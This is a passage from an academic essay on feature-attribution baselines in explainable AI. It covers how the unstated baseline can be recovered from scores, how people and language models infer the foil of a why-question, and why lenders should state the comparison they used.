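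Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, replace the path between two inputs with a path between two distributions. For tabular data, they start by drawing each feature independently from its values in the training data, then gradually favour values closer to those of the input until almost all the weight is on the input itself. The scores add up to the change in the model's average output along this path. The early steps average over a wide range of inputs, so unusual behaviour at a single point on the straight line from a baseline has less influence.

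The starting distribution resembles QII's, so its average output may not be neutral in Hentschel's sense. In the model that hires men who lift well, drawing sex and lifting independently gives an average output of 0.9·0.5 = 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the real applicants. Drawing them independently also produces women who lift well, although the applicant pool has none.

| Method | What the input is compared with | Output there |
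|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | Inputs drawn from the training data | The model's average output |
| Hentschel | Real inputs with predictions near f₀ | The mean outcome or class frequencies |
| Martino and Tschiatschek | An altered version of the same input | Roughly equal class probabilities |
| Murphy and Shrestha | Inputs with independently drawn features | The average over those inputs |

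Benchmarks have not identified a best reference. Martino and Tschiatschek compared their method with ten others on six image classifiers. On five of the six, the sizes of its scores best matched the changes in the model's confidence as pixels were restored. Of the ten existing methods, one that gradually blurs the image was best at ranking pixels, perhaps because the test also removed pixels by blurring them. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines and found that their effects depended on the classifier. On one measure where higher is better, uniform noise scored 0.618 and zeros 0.591 with the classifier EVA-02, but with ResNet101 noise scored 0.455 and zeros 0.489.

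Martino and Tschiatschek also let users replace equal probabilities with a reference that fits a specific question. Someone who wants to know why a model chose "beagle" rather than "foxhound" could use a tie between those two classes. That would specify the foil, but many pictures could produce that tie, and the scores would still depend on which one the software found.

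## What the scores alone reveal about the baseline

Attribution software does not always report the baseline it used, so a reader may have only a list of scores. To find out whether the scores answer their question, the reader would have to recover the baseline from the scores, use it to work out which comparison the method computed, and infer from that which comparison someone intended. Recovering the baseline is a mathematical problem, and how much of it a reader can recover depends on what they know besides the scores.

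Little published work seems to address this problem, and the closest research is about privacy. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Four of them reconstruct private data, such as a customer's record or a person's race or sex, but none of the four tries to recover a baseline. Those attackers use the scores to work out the input, whereas our reader already has both and wants the baseline. The same formulas relate the scores, the input and the baseline, and solving them for the baseline takes only elementary algebra.

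### From the scores to a baseline

Suppose the refused loan applicant, who has an income of 4 and a debt of 2, receives scores of −2 for income and −3 for debt. If the method satisfies completeness, the total of −5 is the applicant's output minus the baseline's output. An applicant who knows that their own output is 2 can therefore work out that

f(x') = f(x) − Σᵢ sᵢ = 2 − (−5) = 7

where sᵢ is the score for feature i. Sarpong and Commey describe a standard additive form in which a constant plus the scores equals f(x). The constant is f(x'), so a report that includes it makes the subtraction unnecessary.

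The lender approves anyone with an output of 5 or more, so it would have approved the baseline applicant, whose output is 7. But many applicants have an output of 7, including one with an income of 3.5 and no debt, so the output doesn't identify the baseline. If our applicant also knows that more income never lowers the output, and the method is integrated gradients or a single-baseline Shapley value, they can infer from income's score of −2 that the baseline had a higher income than theirs.

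It is hard to learn much more about the baseline from the scores without knowing the model. With ten features, the Shapley value condenses the outputs for 1,024 sets of features into ten scores. In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that with three or more features, the outputs can always be changed without changing any of the scores. These changes can be large enough to alter the best order in which to add the features.

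If the applicant knows the model's weights, and none of them is zero, they can recover the whole baseline. In a linear model, each score is the feature's weight wᵢ times the difference between the input and the baseline, so

x'ᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ / wᵢ

This gives an income of 4 − (−2)/2 = 5 and a debt of 2 − (−3)/(−3) = 1, which are the average applicant's values. The applicant does not need to know which of the usual methods the lender used. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that for a linear model, every method gives these scores if it satisfies completeness and linearity and gives ignored features a score of zero. They also show that enforcing completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, a model that outputs 1 for everyone ignores every feature, so every score should be 0, but without a baseline the scores would have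 to add up to 1.

In *Mitigation and Evaluation the Risk of Feature Inference Attack*, Toma and Kikuchi use the same equation for Shapley values but solve it for the private input. They show that an attacker who has explanations for enough of their own records can fit a linear formula that turns other people's scores back into inputs, without knowing the weights or the baseline. On a dataset with 14 features, the attack recovered every feature correctly.

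Someone can also find the baseline without knowing the weights. Suppose two applicants with incomes of 4 and 6 receive income scores of −2 and 2. The score rises by 4 when income rises by 2, so the weight is 2. The score would be 0 at an income of 5, so the baseline's income is 5. This could be a privacy problem if the lender used a real customer as the baseline, because applicants could work out that customer's income and debt from their own explanations. Oksuz and colleagues note that formal privacy protections need to cover private reference data as well as the input being explained.

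### When several baselines fit

The formula for a linear model divides by the weight, so it fails for any feature whose weight is 0. If age has a weight of 0 in the lender's model, its score is 0 whatever the baseline age is. A very small weight magnifies rounding errors. With a weight of 0.01 and scores rounded to two decimal places, the recovered baseline value could be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction.

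Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, had a similar difficulty reconstructing inputs from explanations on Google, Microsoft and IBM platforms. With 100 queries and no background data, their attack recovered at least 30% of the features, with an average error of 14%. Unimportant features were harder to recover because very different values can produce nearly the same score.

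In a non-linear model, several baselines can fit the scores even if every feature matters. Take f = x² at x = 2, and suppose the score is 3. The model's output at the baseline x' must be 4 − 3 = 1, so x' is either 1 or −1. Using another attribution method would not help identify which, because Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that when a model uses only one feature, completeness and a zero score for ignored features force that feature's score to be f(x) − f(x'). Explaining other inputs would not help either, because the score is always x² − x'², which is the same for x' = 1 and x' = −1.

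If the model is flat over some range, many baselines can fit the same scores. The lender that awards up to one point for time in the current job gives the full point to everyone with at least a year. If an applicant with two years in the job gets a score of 0 for that feature, the baseline could be any tenure of a year or more.

Interactions between features can also leave more than one possibility. For f = x₁·x₂, integrated gradients gives

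s₁ = (x₁ − x'₁)·(x₂ + x'₂)/2

s₂ = (x₂ − x'₂)·(x₁ + x'₁)/2

At the input (1, 1), the baselines (1, 0) and (0, −1) both give scores of 0 and 1. Explaining a second input with the same baseline would show which one was used. At the input (2, 1), the scores are 0.5 and 1.5 if the baseline is (1, 0), but 0 and 2 if it is (0, −1).

When features interact, the reader may also need to know the attribution method to infer the baseline from the scores. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) gives scores of 1 and 0. A reader who took these for Shapley values would conclude that the baseline's second feature was at least 1, but it was 0.

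Luo and colleagues acknowledge that for most types of model, Shapley values are not guaranteed to identify a unique input, although they never saw two inputs with the same scores in their experiments. The examples above show that the scores are not guaranteed to identify a unique baseline either.

### Averages and rescaled heatmaps

If the method averages over a reference distribution, the scores for a linear model depend on that distribution only through the mean of each feature, so a reader can recover only those means.

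For example, the loan scores of −2 and −3 could come from a comparison with one applicant who has an income of 5 and a debt of 1. They could also be averages from comparisons with two very different applicants, one with no income or debt and the other with an income of 10 and a debt of 2. The income scores against these two applicants are +8 and −12, which average −2, and the debt scores are −6 and 0, which average −3.

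If the model is non-linear, a reader may be able to recover other averages. With f = x², they can find the average of the squared baselines. With f = x₁·x₂ and enough explanations, they can find the average baseline value of each feature and the average product of the two values, but nothing else about the baseline distribution.

Readers may be unable to tell similar reference datasets apart in practice. According to *RelShap* (2026), taking the reference from the training data or the full dataset makes a negligible difference to Shapley explanations, as long as the two have similar distributions. Sampling makes the baseline even harder to recover. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs with different background samples can produce different explanations for the same input and model. From one run, a reader can at best recover the mean of the sample. If incomes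 have a standard deviation of 2, the mean of 100 randomly chosen applicants will typically miss the population mean by about 0.2.

A heatmap may contain even less information than the scores. Software may divide all the scores by the largest absolute score so that the colours use their full range. The scores then no longer add up to the gap in output, and even a reader who knows the loan model cannot tell which baseline in this table was used.

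| Baseline income, debt | Original scores | Rescaled scores | Output at the baseline | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 1.5 | −1, −1.5 | −0.67, −1 | 4.5 | Refuse |
| 5, 1 | −2, −3 | −0.67, −1 | 7 | Approve |
| 6, 0 | −4, −6 | −0.67, −1 | 12 | Approve |

The reader cannot even tell whether the lender would have approved the baseline applicant.

Some heatmaps show only the absolute values of the scores. If the applicant sees scores of 2 and 3, the baseline's income could be 3 or 5 and its debt 1 or 3. The four combinations have outputs of 3, −3, 7 and 1. Only an income of 5 with a debt of 1 would get a loan, so an applicant who knew that the baseline was an approved customer could still identify it.

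### From the baseline to the computed contrast

A reader who has recovered the baseline exactly still needs to know what its numbers represent. If the lender centres its data, the same calculation gives a baseline of (0, 0), which a reader unaware of the centring might mistake for a person with no income and no debts.

The reader also has to know which output the method explained. In the classifier that uses fur and whiskers, comparing with the furry baseline gives scores of 0 and 1 for both the cat logit and "cat minus car". Someone with the model, the scores and the baseline could not tell whether the explanation had a foil. They could tell if they also knew the explained output's value at the baseline, which is 3 for the cat logit and 5 for the difference. A developer can look up the encoding and the target in the code, which is much easier than inferring them.

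### From the computed contrast to the intended one

Suppose the reader knows that the loan scores of −2 and −3 compare the applicant with someone who has an income of 5, a debt of 1 and an output of 7. The lender's software might have used that baseline for several reasons. An analyst may have chosen it because it is the average applicant, to see what was unusual about this application. A loan officer may have chosen it because its output is above the pass mark, to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them. Or perhaps nobody chose it, because the software centres the data and uses zeros by default.

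The method calculates the scores from the model, the input, the baseline and the target, so a person's question affects them only if it influences one of these. If two people ask different questions about the same model and input, and the software uses its default settings for both, they get identical scores, and nobody can tell from the scores alone which question each person asked.

The same ambiguity arises with images. Someone who used a baseline of zeros might have wanted an input that gave the network no information, or might have accepted the default. The reason for choosing a baseline matters when circumstances change. If the average loan applicant's output fell below 5, the analyst would still want to compare applicants with the average, but the loan officer would need a different baseline.

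A well-chosen baseline sometimes makes its purpose obvious. Suppose the applicant's scores are 0 for income and −3 for debt, from which they recover a baseline with an income of 4 and a debt of 1. This imaginary person has the applicant's income and exactly the pass mark of 5, so the baseline was probably chosen to show how much less debt would have secured the loan. Similarly, Martino and Tschiatschek cite work in particle physics that averages over baselines from background events, the ordinary collisions that physicists try to distinguish from the ones they are looking for. Anyone who saw the list of events could guess the baselines' purpose. They would need the list, though, because the scores would give them averages at most.

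A baseline's purpose is also easier to identify when there are few possibilities. For denial notices, the CFPB accepts a comparison with people who only just passed or with all applicants. If we know that the lender used one of these, and that the average applicant scores 7, we can tell which one from the output at the baseline. We can get that output from completeness without knowing the model's weights.

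The reply therefore holds when someone chose the baseline for a reason and the reader knows enough about the situation to recognise it. An applicant who did not know the pass mark would see nothing special about an output of 5. A default baseline can also look deliberate, as when zeros happen to represent the average applicant.

Even when the purpose is clear, whoever chose the baseline may have a different purpose from the person asking. Suppose the applicant wants to know why the lender approved their neighbour, who has the same debt and a higher income. If the lender instead compares the applicant with someone who has the same income and less debt, debt will be the only factor in the explanation, and the applicant's question will go unanswered.

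## How people and language models infer an unstated contrast

A loan officer who heard this applicant mention the neighbour would probably understand the intended comparison. People rarely state the foil of a why-question, but they usually get a useful answer. Willie Sutton's reply to the priest is funny because he missed a foil that most people would have guessed. According to Miller, most researchers in this area think people are good at inferring the foil.

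### Signals in ordinary speech

When someone asks a question aloud, the stressed word often identifies the foil. In "Why did *Sally* open the window?", the stress suggests that the foil is someone else opening it, while in "Why did Sally open the *window*?", it suggests that the foil is Sally opening something else, such as the door. The philosopher Fred Dretske drew attention to this effect in 1972. Knowing the foil also helps the listener narrow the search for an answer. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* gives the example of explaining why Alex, as opposed to somebody else, ate the cake. A good answer cites a difference between Alex and other people rather than between cake and other foods.

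Listeners can also use their knowledge of what is normal. The psychologist Denis Hilton connected the foil with what the questioner had expected. People often ask why something happened because it surprised them, so the foil tends to be what they thought would happen instead. Miller notes that the foil therefore shows something of how they understand the situation. If someone who always cycles to work arrives by bus, a colleague who asks "Why did you take the bus?" almost certainly means "rather than cycling". A stranger who doesn't know about the bicycle might mean "rather than a taxi". To infer the foil this way, the listener needs some idea of what the questioner knows.

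In 2017, Seth Chin-Parker and Alexandra Bradner showed that people give a different style of explanation when the background to an event changes. They argued that people infer the contrast class from this context. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) point out in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* that this still leaves open which features of the context people use.

A table of attribution scores lacks most of these signals. It may list the largest scores first, but this emphasizes a feature, such as debt, not an alternative amount of debt or an alternative decision. Unless the table includes the baseline, the reader doesn't know what counted as normal. The software usually has no data on what the applicant expected, and the reader can't ask a printed table a follow-up question. The setting still helps a little, since a heading such as "Reasons for refusal" suggests that the foil is approval.

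When nothing signals the contrast, whoever answers a why-question has to infer the questioner's foil, and whoever reads the answer has to infer what it compares. Either inference can be wrong. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

### Guessing what the questioner meant

Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people infer a questioner's foil. They wrote three versions of each of five short scenarios about people's actions, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. Each scenario came with three possible foils. Depending on the scenario, these could involve a different action, person, object, or way of doing the same thing, or the action not happening at all.

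The 200 participants, all in the US, formed four groups of about 50, and everyone read all 15 scenarios. One group saw a why-question, such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and chose the foil they thought the questioner had in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg told them to assume that the questioner knew as much about the scenario as they did. The other three groups chose among the events corresponding to the foils, without having to interpret a why-question. Besch and Gerstenberg checked how well the percentage of participants who chose each event predicted the percentage who chose the corresponding foil.

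| What the group judged | Question | Correlation with the chosen foils |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation beforehand | What could happen next? | 0.58 |
| Closeness | What is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| Expectation in hindsight | What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

Expectations in hindsight alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the chosen foils, and adding closeness and expectations beforehand raised this only to 72%. The three sets of judgments overlapped a lot, with a correlation of 0.86 between expectations beforehand and in hindsight, so their effects are hard to separate. A second analysis used individual choices instead of percentages. Expectations in hindsight and closeness both predicted these choices better than treating the three options as equally likely, but expectations beforehand did worse than that baseline.

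Besch and Gerstenberg think hindsight does better because learning what happened changes which alternatives seem relevant. In one version of the window scenario, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than an open window. Before anything happens, Frank seems as likely to act as Sally. Once we learn that Sally opened the window, we can guess that she was hot too or wanted to do Frank a favour, and it is natural to ask why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead.

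This seems plausible, but asking what could have happened instead is very close to asking for the foil. The high correlation may therefore show only that similar questions get similar answers, and not how people arrive at them. The experiment also couldn't measure how often people infer the foil correctly, because the questioner was fictional and had no foil in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg could measure only which foils people chose and how much they agreed.

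### The same test for language models

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. They asked each question 50 times and had the model reply with a single letter. They counted the scenarios in which the model's most frequent choice of foil matched the most popular human choice. They also calculated the cross-entropy between the human choices and the model's, which measures how badly one set of percentages predicts another, so lower is better. The last two rows of the table are for comparison. Giving each of three options a probability of one third always gives a cross-entropy of 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3.

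| Source of the predictions | Top human choice matched, out of 15 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 2.63 |
| One third for each option | 5 expected by chance | 1.10 |
| Half of the participants, predicting the other half | not reported | 0.86 |

Llama and GPT-5.2 usually picked the foil people chose most often, while Qwen did no better than chance. But all four models predicted the spread of human choices worse than assigning equal probability to each foil would have. This is probably because they gave almost the same answer all 50 times, even when people were divided.

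People disagreed quite often, even though they had all read the same few sentences and had only three foils to choose from. A group that split 65%, 25% and 10% among the three foils would have a cross-entropy of 0.86 with itself, so the human figure suggests roughly that much disagreement. If the foils that people choose for others resemble the ones they have in mind themselves, a chatbot that always picked the most popular foil would still misunderstand a sizeable minority of questioners.

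The models' choices of foil were also less consistent with their own judgments about what could have happened instead. Those judgments accounted for 37% of the variation in GPT-5.2's choices and 31% in Llama's, compared with 67% for people. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that the models follow likely sequences of words that happen to overlap with human answers. This is a conjecture, because the experiment recorded only the models' answers and not how they produced them.

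Current models may well do better, since they are stronger and these four had to answer with a single letter, which left no room to reason in writing. It is less clear whether the human results would carry over to questions about a model's output. The scenarios all concerned people's actions, in situations familiar to participants, such as opening a window in a hot room. Few loan applicants have a comparable sense of what a credit model might have done instead. Besch and Gerstenberg also note that written questions leave out vocal stress, which might have reduced the disagreement.

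### Inferring what the speaker considered normal

A listener can also infer the unstated background from an explanation. Suppose your flatmate Suzy has to pass anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, and you know she is good at only one of them. She tells you she got in because she passed anatomy. You would probably conclude that anatomy was the exam she had expected to fail. This example comes from Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg's *Inference From Explanation* (2022), which tested whether people reliably draw such conclusions.

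Some participants watched clips in which two balls rolled towards barriers. One barrier let a ball through 80% of the time and the other 20%. In the test clip, both balls got through and knocked a third ball through a gate. Some saw a version in which it took both balls to move the third, and others saw one in which either ball was enough. The remaining participants saw a similar story about a motion detector and two employees, one of whom had orders to stay away.

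Participants first chose an explanation themselves. When the outcome required both causes, 89% cited the abnormal one (the ball that was unlikely to get through or the employee who broke the rule), compared with only 32% when either cause was enough. Participants then read an explanation by a fictional participant called Ben and judged whether the cause he cited was normal or abnormal. On a scale where 100 means certainly abnormal, the 154 participants' ratings averaged 84.6 when the outcome required both causes and 41.4 when either was enough.

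A second experiment, with 143 people, reversed the task. Participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer whether the outcome required both. On a scale where 100 means certainly both, they averaged 74.1 if Ben had cited the abnormal cause and 27.3 if he had cited the normal one. Bayes' rule predicts the first number well. In this experiment, 87% of people cited the abnormal cause themselves when it took both and 33% when either was enough. If the two arrangements are equally likely to begin with, the probability that it took both is

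0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

For the normal cause, the corresponding calculation is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16, so participants were more cautious than the rule. (Kirfel and colleagues give 0.275 here, which is actually the probability that either cause was enough after Ben cites the abnormal one.)

These inferences work because speakers and listeners choose explanations in similar ways. Kirfel and colleagues found that participants tended to interpret Ben's explanation in line with what they would have said themselves. An attribution method computes its scores from a formula, so a reader who interprets them like a person's explanation can go wrong. With the all-zero baseline, our loan applicant's income scores +8. If a person had singled out the income in this way, we might conclude that it was unusually high, when it is actually below average. With the average applicant as the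 baseline, the score of −2 gives the right impression, because that baseline does represent what is normal.

### How people read scores

Studies of attribution charts suggest that readers often fill in missing information without noticing. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which a total of 546 people read explanations of predicted house prices. Some saw bar charts, which show only the scores. Others saw waterfall plots, which start at the model's average prediction and add the scores one by one to reach the prediction for the house. A waterfall plot therefore shows the model's output at the reference, but not what kind of house the reference represents.

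People gave about the same number of correct answers with either kind of chart, even to questions about how scores add up. They did worse with a third design, the force plot, in the first experiment, and redesigning the waterfall and force plots for the second experiment didn't clearly improve results. This suggests that drawing a starting point on the chart is not enough to improve people's understanding of the scores. It doesn't show that readers ignore the average prediction, because none of the questions were about what the scores compared the house with.

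Collaris and colleagues also asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. No one can tell this from Shapley scores alone, but 91% of participants said the price would rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many relied on common sense, such as the idea that more crime lowers house prices.

Attribution scores can't show whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, partly because the baseline is unstated. Suppose a lender's model is a weighted sum and an applicant's age scores −2. Either the output rises with age and the applicant is younger than the baseline, or it falls with age and the applicant is older. A reader who knew the baseline age could tell which. In a nonlinear model, even the baseline might not be enough, since a feature that raised the output up to the applicant's value could lower it beyond that value.

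Readers can be confident about such mistakes. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four types of explanation for models that predict the risk of chronic disease. One was a chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall, which is simpler than an attribution for a single patient. When the chart could confirm or refute a statement, 68% of participants judged the statement correctly. Participants also judged statements that the explanations left open, for which the right answer was "cannot infer". They did best with counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would lead to a different prediction, but only 39% answered correctly. They did significantly worse with the feature chart, and those who judged its open statement incorrectly were more confident than those who judged it correctly.

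In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) looked more closely at how these mistakes arise by interviewing nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores requests for a higher credit-card limit. Four of the nine used a feature's attribution score to decide whether raising that feature would help. One reasoned that three features "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". The chart did not show that the values were low, or what they were low compared with, so this person had supplied a reference without realising it.

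In a follow-up experiment with 316 people, about half saw SHAP scores and the rest saw another type of explanation. Some participants received only the explanation and a short note on its purpose. The others could first practise with one of two versions of a chatbot. Both versions pointed out when the explanation could not answer a participant's question, and one also provided a second explanation that could. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The table gives the share of correct answers for those who saw SHAP scores. For the unanswerable questions, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

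| Preparation | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also adds an explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, so the chatbots did more than make people more willing to say "cannot tell". People who used the better version still failed to recognise about a third of the unanswerable questions.

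Technical knowledge may not prevent the problem. Kumar and colleagues observe that developers have no standard procedure for turning Shapley values into a statement about a model's behaviour, so they rely on their own idea of what the values mean. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) makes a similar point about explanations that show which training examples influenced a model. If the explanation leaves out how the model connects two images, readers can make their own, possibly wrong, assumptions.

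The evidence that readers misjudge the baseline is indirect, because none of the three user studies asked participants which baseline they had assumed. People who overlook so many other gaps probably don't reliably notice an unstated baseline either. A direct test could show several groups the same scores with different descriptions of the situation, then ask whom the applicant had been compared with.

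### How far context can help

In everyday conversation, context usually seems to be enough to identify the unstated contrast. The two people often have similar knowledge and expectations, and the questioner can say so if the answer addresses the wrong contrast. Some questions about models are nearly as easy. When a refused applicant asks why, almost anyone would guess that the foil is approval, and a language model probably could too.

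But this settles only the output contrast, and an attribution also needs a baseline. In conversation, listeners can often infer this second contrast with little effort. Besch and Gerstenberg observe that once we know what happened, the cause the speaker cites and one of the two alternatives, the other alternative is fairly easy to infer. If Sutton robs banks rather than other places because banks are where the money is, the implied contrast is with places that have less money.

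We can run the model on a baseline applicant to see whether the lender would have approved them, but we can't work back from the foil "barely approved" to a single baseline, because several different applicants in the loan example score exactly 5. A listener who correctly guesses that the applicant means "refused rather than approved" therefore still has to decide whether to compare the applicant with someone who owes less or someone who earns more.

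## Stating the contrast explicitly

The lender can settle this by telling the applicant which comparison it made. One sentence would be enough, such as "We compared you with someone who has your income and owes $10,000 less." The applicant would then know that the explanation is about owing less, and could ask for another if they wanted to know about earning more.

The case for requiring feature attributions to state their baseline rests on three claims: scores change with the baseline, readers usually can't work out the baseline from the scores, and readers who don't know the baseline tend to assume one. If all three are true, readers can easily misread correct scores when the baseline is left unstated.

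Changing the baseline changes the scores as a matter of arithmetic, but it doesn't always change the conclusion. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit records, the leading reason stayed the same for 68% of declined applicants when the comparison group changed. An applicant who sees only one set of scores can't tell whether they are among the 68%. The change isn't a defect in the method either. Sarpong and Commey count dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline out or present their scores as canonical. Otherwise, scores from different baselines are answers to different questions. A plain gradient has no baseline to state, but researchers still need to state its units.

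The main exceptions to the claim that readers can't recover the baseline are people who know the model's weights, and refused applicants rarely do.

The claim about readers has the weakest support because the evidence is indirect. A note might not help most applicants, since showing people the average prediction did not improve their answers about house prices. But a debt adviser or regulator who checks explanations for other people could use the note even if most applicants ignored it.

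A shared convention might make the note unnecessary, but there isn't one yet. Some software compares the input with zeros, some with blurred pictures and some with samples of the data, and Hentschel's default question is one proposal among several. If every attribution used the average of the training data, readers would have to learn this only once, just as hikers read heights on a map correctly without a reminder that they are measured from sea level. A lender can adopt its own convention, but it then has to tell applicants what the convention is.

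Even a universal convention for choosing baselines would give some people accurate explanations that don't answer their questions. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) describes a loan applicant called Ruth, who is refused because her predicted probability of success is 0.73 and the model approves people only at 0.74 or above. The average prediction is 0.70, so Shapley values calculated against the whole dataset would add up to about +0.03. They would explain why Ruth did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why she was refused. The average is just as unhelpful a baseline for the 188 other applicants in the data with predictions between 0.70 and 0.74.

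Stating the reference would let Ruth see that those scores are irrelevant to her and ask for a different comparison.

### When the person asking cannot name a foil

Merrick and Taly want users to choose a contrastive question before anyone calculates scores, but many people would struggle to do so. Even when Besch and Gerstenberg offered only three foils for a simple story, participants often disagreed about which one a questioner meant. This makes it harder to find the comparison an applicant wants, but a lender can still state the comparison it made without any input from the applicant.

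A system can predict a suitable foil from other people's choices instead of asking the user for one. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a task in which people chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. One model scored each exercise for intensity, goals and preferences, using weights learned from an expert's choices. A second model of the same form learned its weights from the choices of people without expertise. The recommendation usually came from the expert model, and the foil was the second model's highest-scoring exercise among those remaining.

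The system compared the two exercises on each dimension, multiplied the differences by the expert weights and kept the dimensions that differed. GPT-4 then turned the result into prose. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, the system recommended Pilates, with the explanation that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that Pilates does more for flexibility.

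The 628 participants each did five tasks alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then five more alone. The system was designed to give poor advice on some of the 14, so its recommendations were right 71.4% of the time. The table shows how often people followed the poor advice and how well they did on the last five tasks, adjusted for how well they had done on the first five.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards | Poor advice followed |
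|---|---|---|
| Explanation against the predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Explanation against the person's own earlier choice | 43% | 59% |
| Explanation against a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Explanation of the recommendation alone | 39% | 58% |
| No AI | 32% | – |

People learned significantly more with the predicted foil than with an explanation of the recommendation alone. The two groups made about equally accurate decisions with the system's help. The evidence that the foil has to be good is weaker, because the predicted foil's advantage over a random one was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was often a reasonable choice for the character. A random medical treatment would usually be a much worse foil.

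People's own choices did not work better as foils, which is more surprising because these were the alternatives they had in mind. One possible reason is that people who had already chosen the recommended exercise got an ordinary explanation, so this group saw fewer contrasts. People who gave an answer first also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a predicted foil. A system that asks everyone for a foil may therefore be less pleasant to use without teaching them more.

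None of the explanations protected people from poor advice. When the system recommended a poor exercise, its foil was an even worse exercise, so the comparison made the recommendation look good. The study covered only one task and short-term learning. Its single model of the average person could not account for the large differences between individuals.

The system displayed the foil it had predicted, so someone who had been thinking of swimming could see that the explanation was about resistance training. In this task, the foil also determines the baseline, because the exercise is an input to the scoring model and the system compares one exercise with another. For a loan, predicting that the foil is approval does not determine the baseline.

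Watson's method also specifies the reference, a group that Watson calls a relevant subspace, and calculates Shapley values from it. Everyone in the group has the alternative outcome, such as approval, and resembles the person asking in any features that person wants to hold fixed, such as age or sex. A chosen distribution determines how their other features vary.

Several groups usually qualify, so the method chooses between them using the person's beliefs and preferences. It calculates a list of scores for each group, then estimates what the person would do after reading each list, how likely each result would be and how much the person would value it. It selects the group whose scores lead to the highest expected value. Watson proves that the resulting scores are the only ones that satisfy both the standard Shapley axioms and this requirement of usefulness.

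Ruth wants to buy a house soon, so she would rather change the terms of the loan than wait until she has saved more. Watson compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. The length of the loan scores −0.115 in log odds, her savings 0.013 and her job 0.128. Watson concludes that she should consider a shorter loan, since hers is about twice as long as the group's average. But the largest negative score, −0.168, is for her age, 26, which she cannot change. Age presumably has a score because the group matched hers only approximately.

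In another example, two patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical medical records and the same high predicted risk from diabetes. Bert loves bread and pasta, while Ernie loves meat. The method uses a different reference group for each patient, so the scores differ.

| Patient | Preferred diet | Body mass index | Blood pressure | Sum of all ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bert | Low-fat | 94.9 | 29.2 | 146.1 |
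| Ernie | Low-carb | 42.6 | 66.9 | 129.0 |

The prediction is the same for both lists, so the sums differ because the two reference groups have different average predictions. A doctor who saw both lists without the references might well suspect a software error. Stating the references is therefore more important when they are chosen to suit individuals.

The method also requires a lot of its users. Watson largely assumes that they have an alternative outcome in mind, and leaves them to propose the candidate groups. They must also be able to at least rank the resulting explanations by usefulness. Ruth may find it easier to say which changes she could make than to name a foil, but someone still has to ask her.

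### References chosen for the answer they give

Watson acknowledges that people could search through references until they find one that supports what they already believe. One of Watson's own examples shows how this could happen. It concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and a young Black defendant who is deciding whether to sue its makers for racial bias. Suing is worth 5 to him if the tool is biased and −1 if it is not, while not suing is worth 0. If p is the probability of bias, the expected value of suing is

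5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1

If the odds of bias are even, suing has an expected value of 2. Watson treats a higher attribution score for race among Black defendants than among others as evidence that raises the probability of bias. The gap in scores is larger when the reference group is 356 young defendants with prior offences and low predicted risk than when it is the whole dataset. Watson prefers the smaller group because it gives suing a higher expected value.

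This seems a poor way to find out whether the tool is biased. Keeping the result with the highest expected value will favour references that make bias look likely, whether or not the tool is biased. The defendant would do better to choose the reference before seeing any scores, because it fits his question.

Watson gives three replies to the general worry. First, if no cases meet the user's conditions, the search fails. Second, if only a few do, the scores will be unstable, and a statistical test should reveal this. Third, because people will disagree about the right reference, they should state the one they used, which makes manipulation harder. The first two replies help little when hundreds of cases qualify, as they did here. The third is more convincing, and it supports stating the contrast no matter who chooses it.

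Lenders have more opportunity than defendants to choose a convenient reference. Suppose a lender's model deducts points from people in a particular district. If the lender compares a refused applicant with approved people from the same district, address gets a score of 0. Stating the reference would not prevent this, but it would let an investigator notice that everyone in the reference group lived in the applicant's district.

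Reporting several references side by side would make such a choice less effective. If the lender also had to compare the applicant with approved people from all districts, the deduction would appear in the second list. The lender could still select references that all hide the same thing, so either the lender or a regulator should settle the set before the lender sees the application. Adding references also makes the report longer, and applicants may not read a long report.

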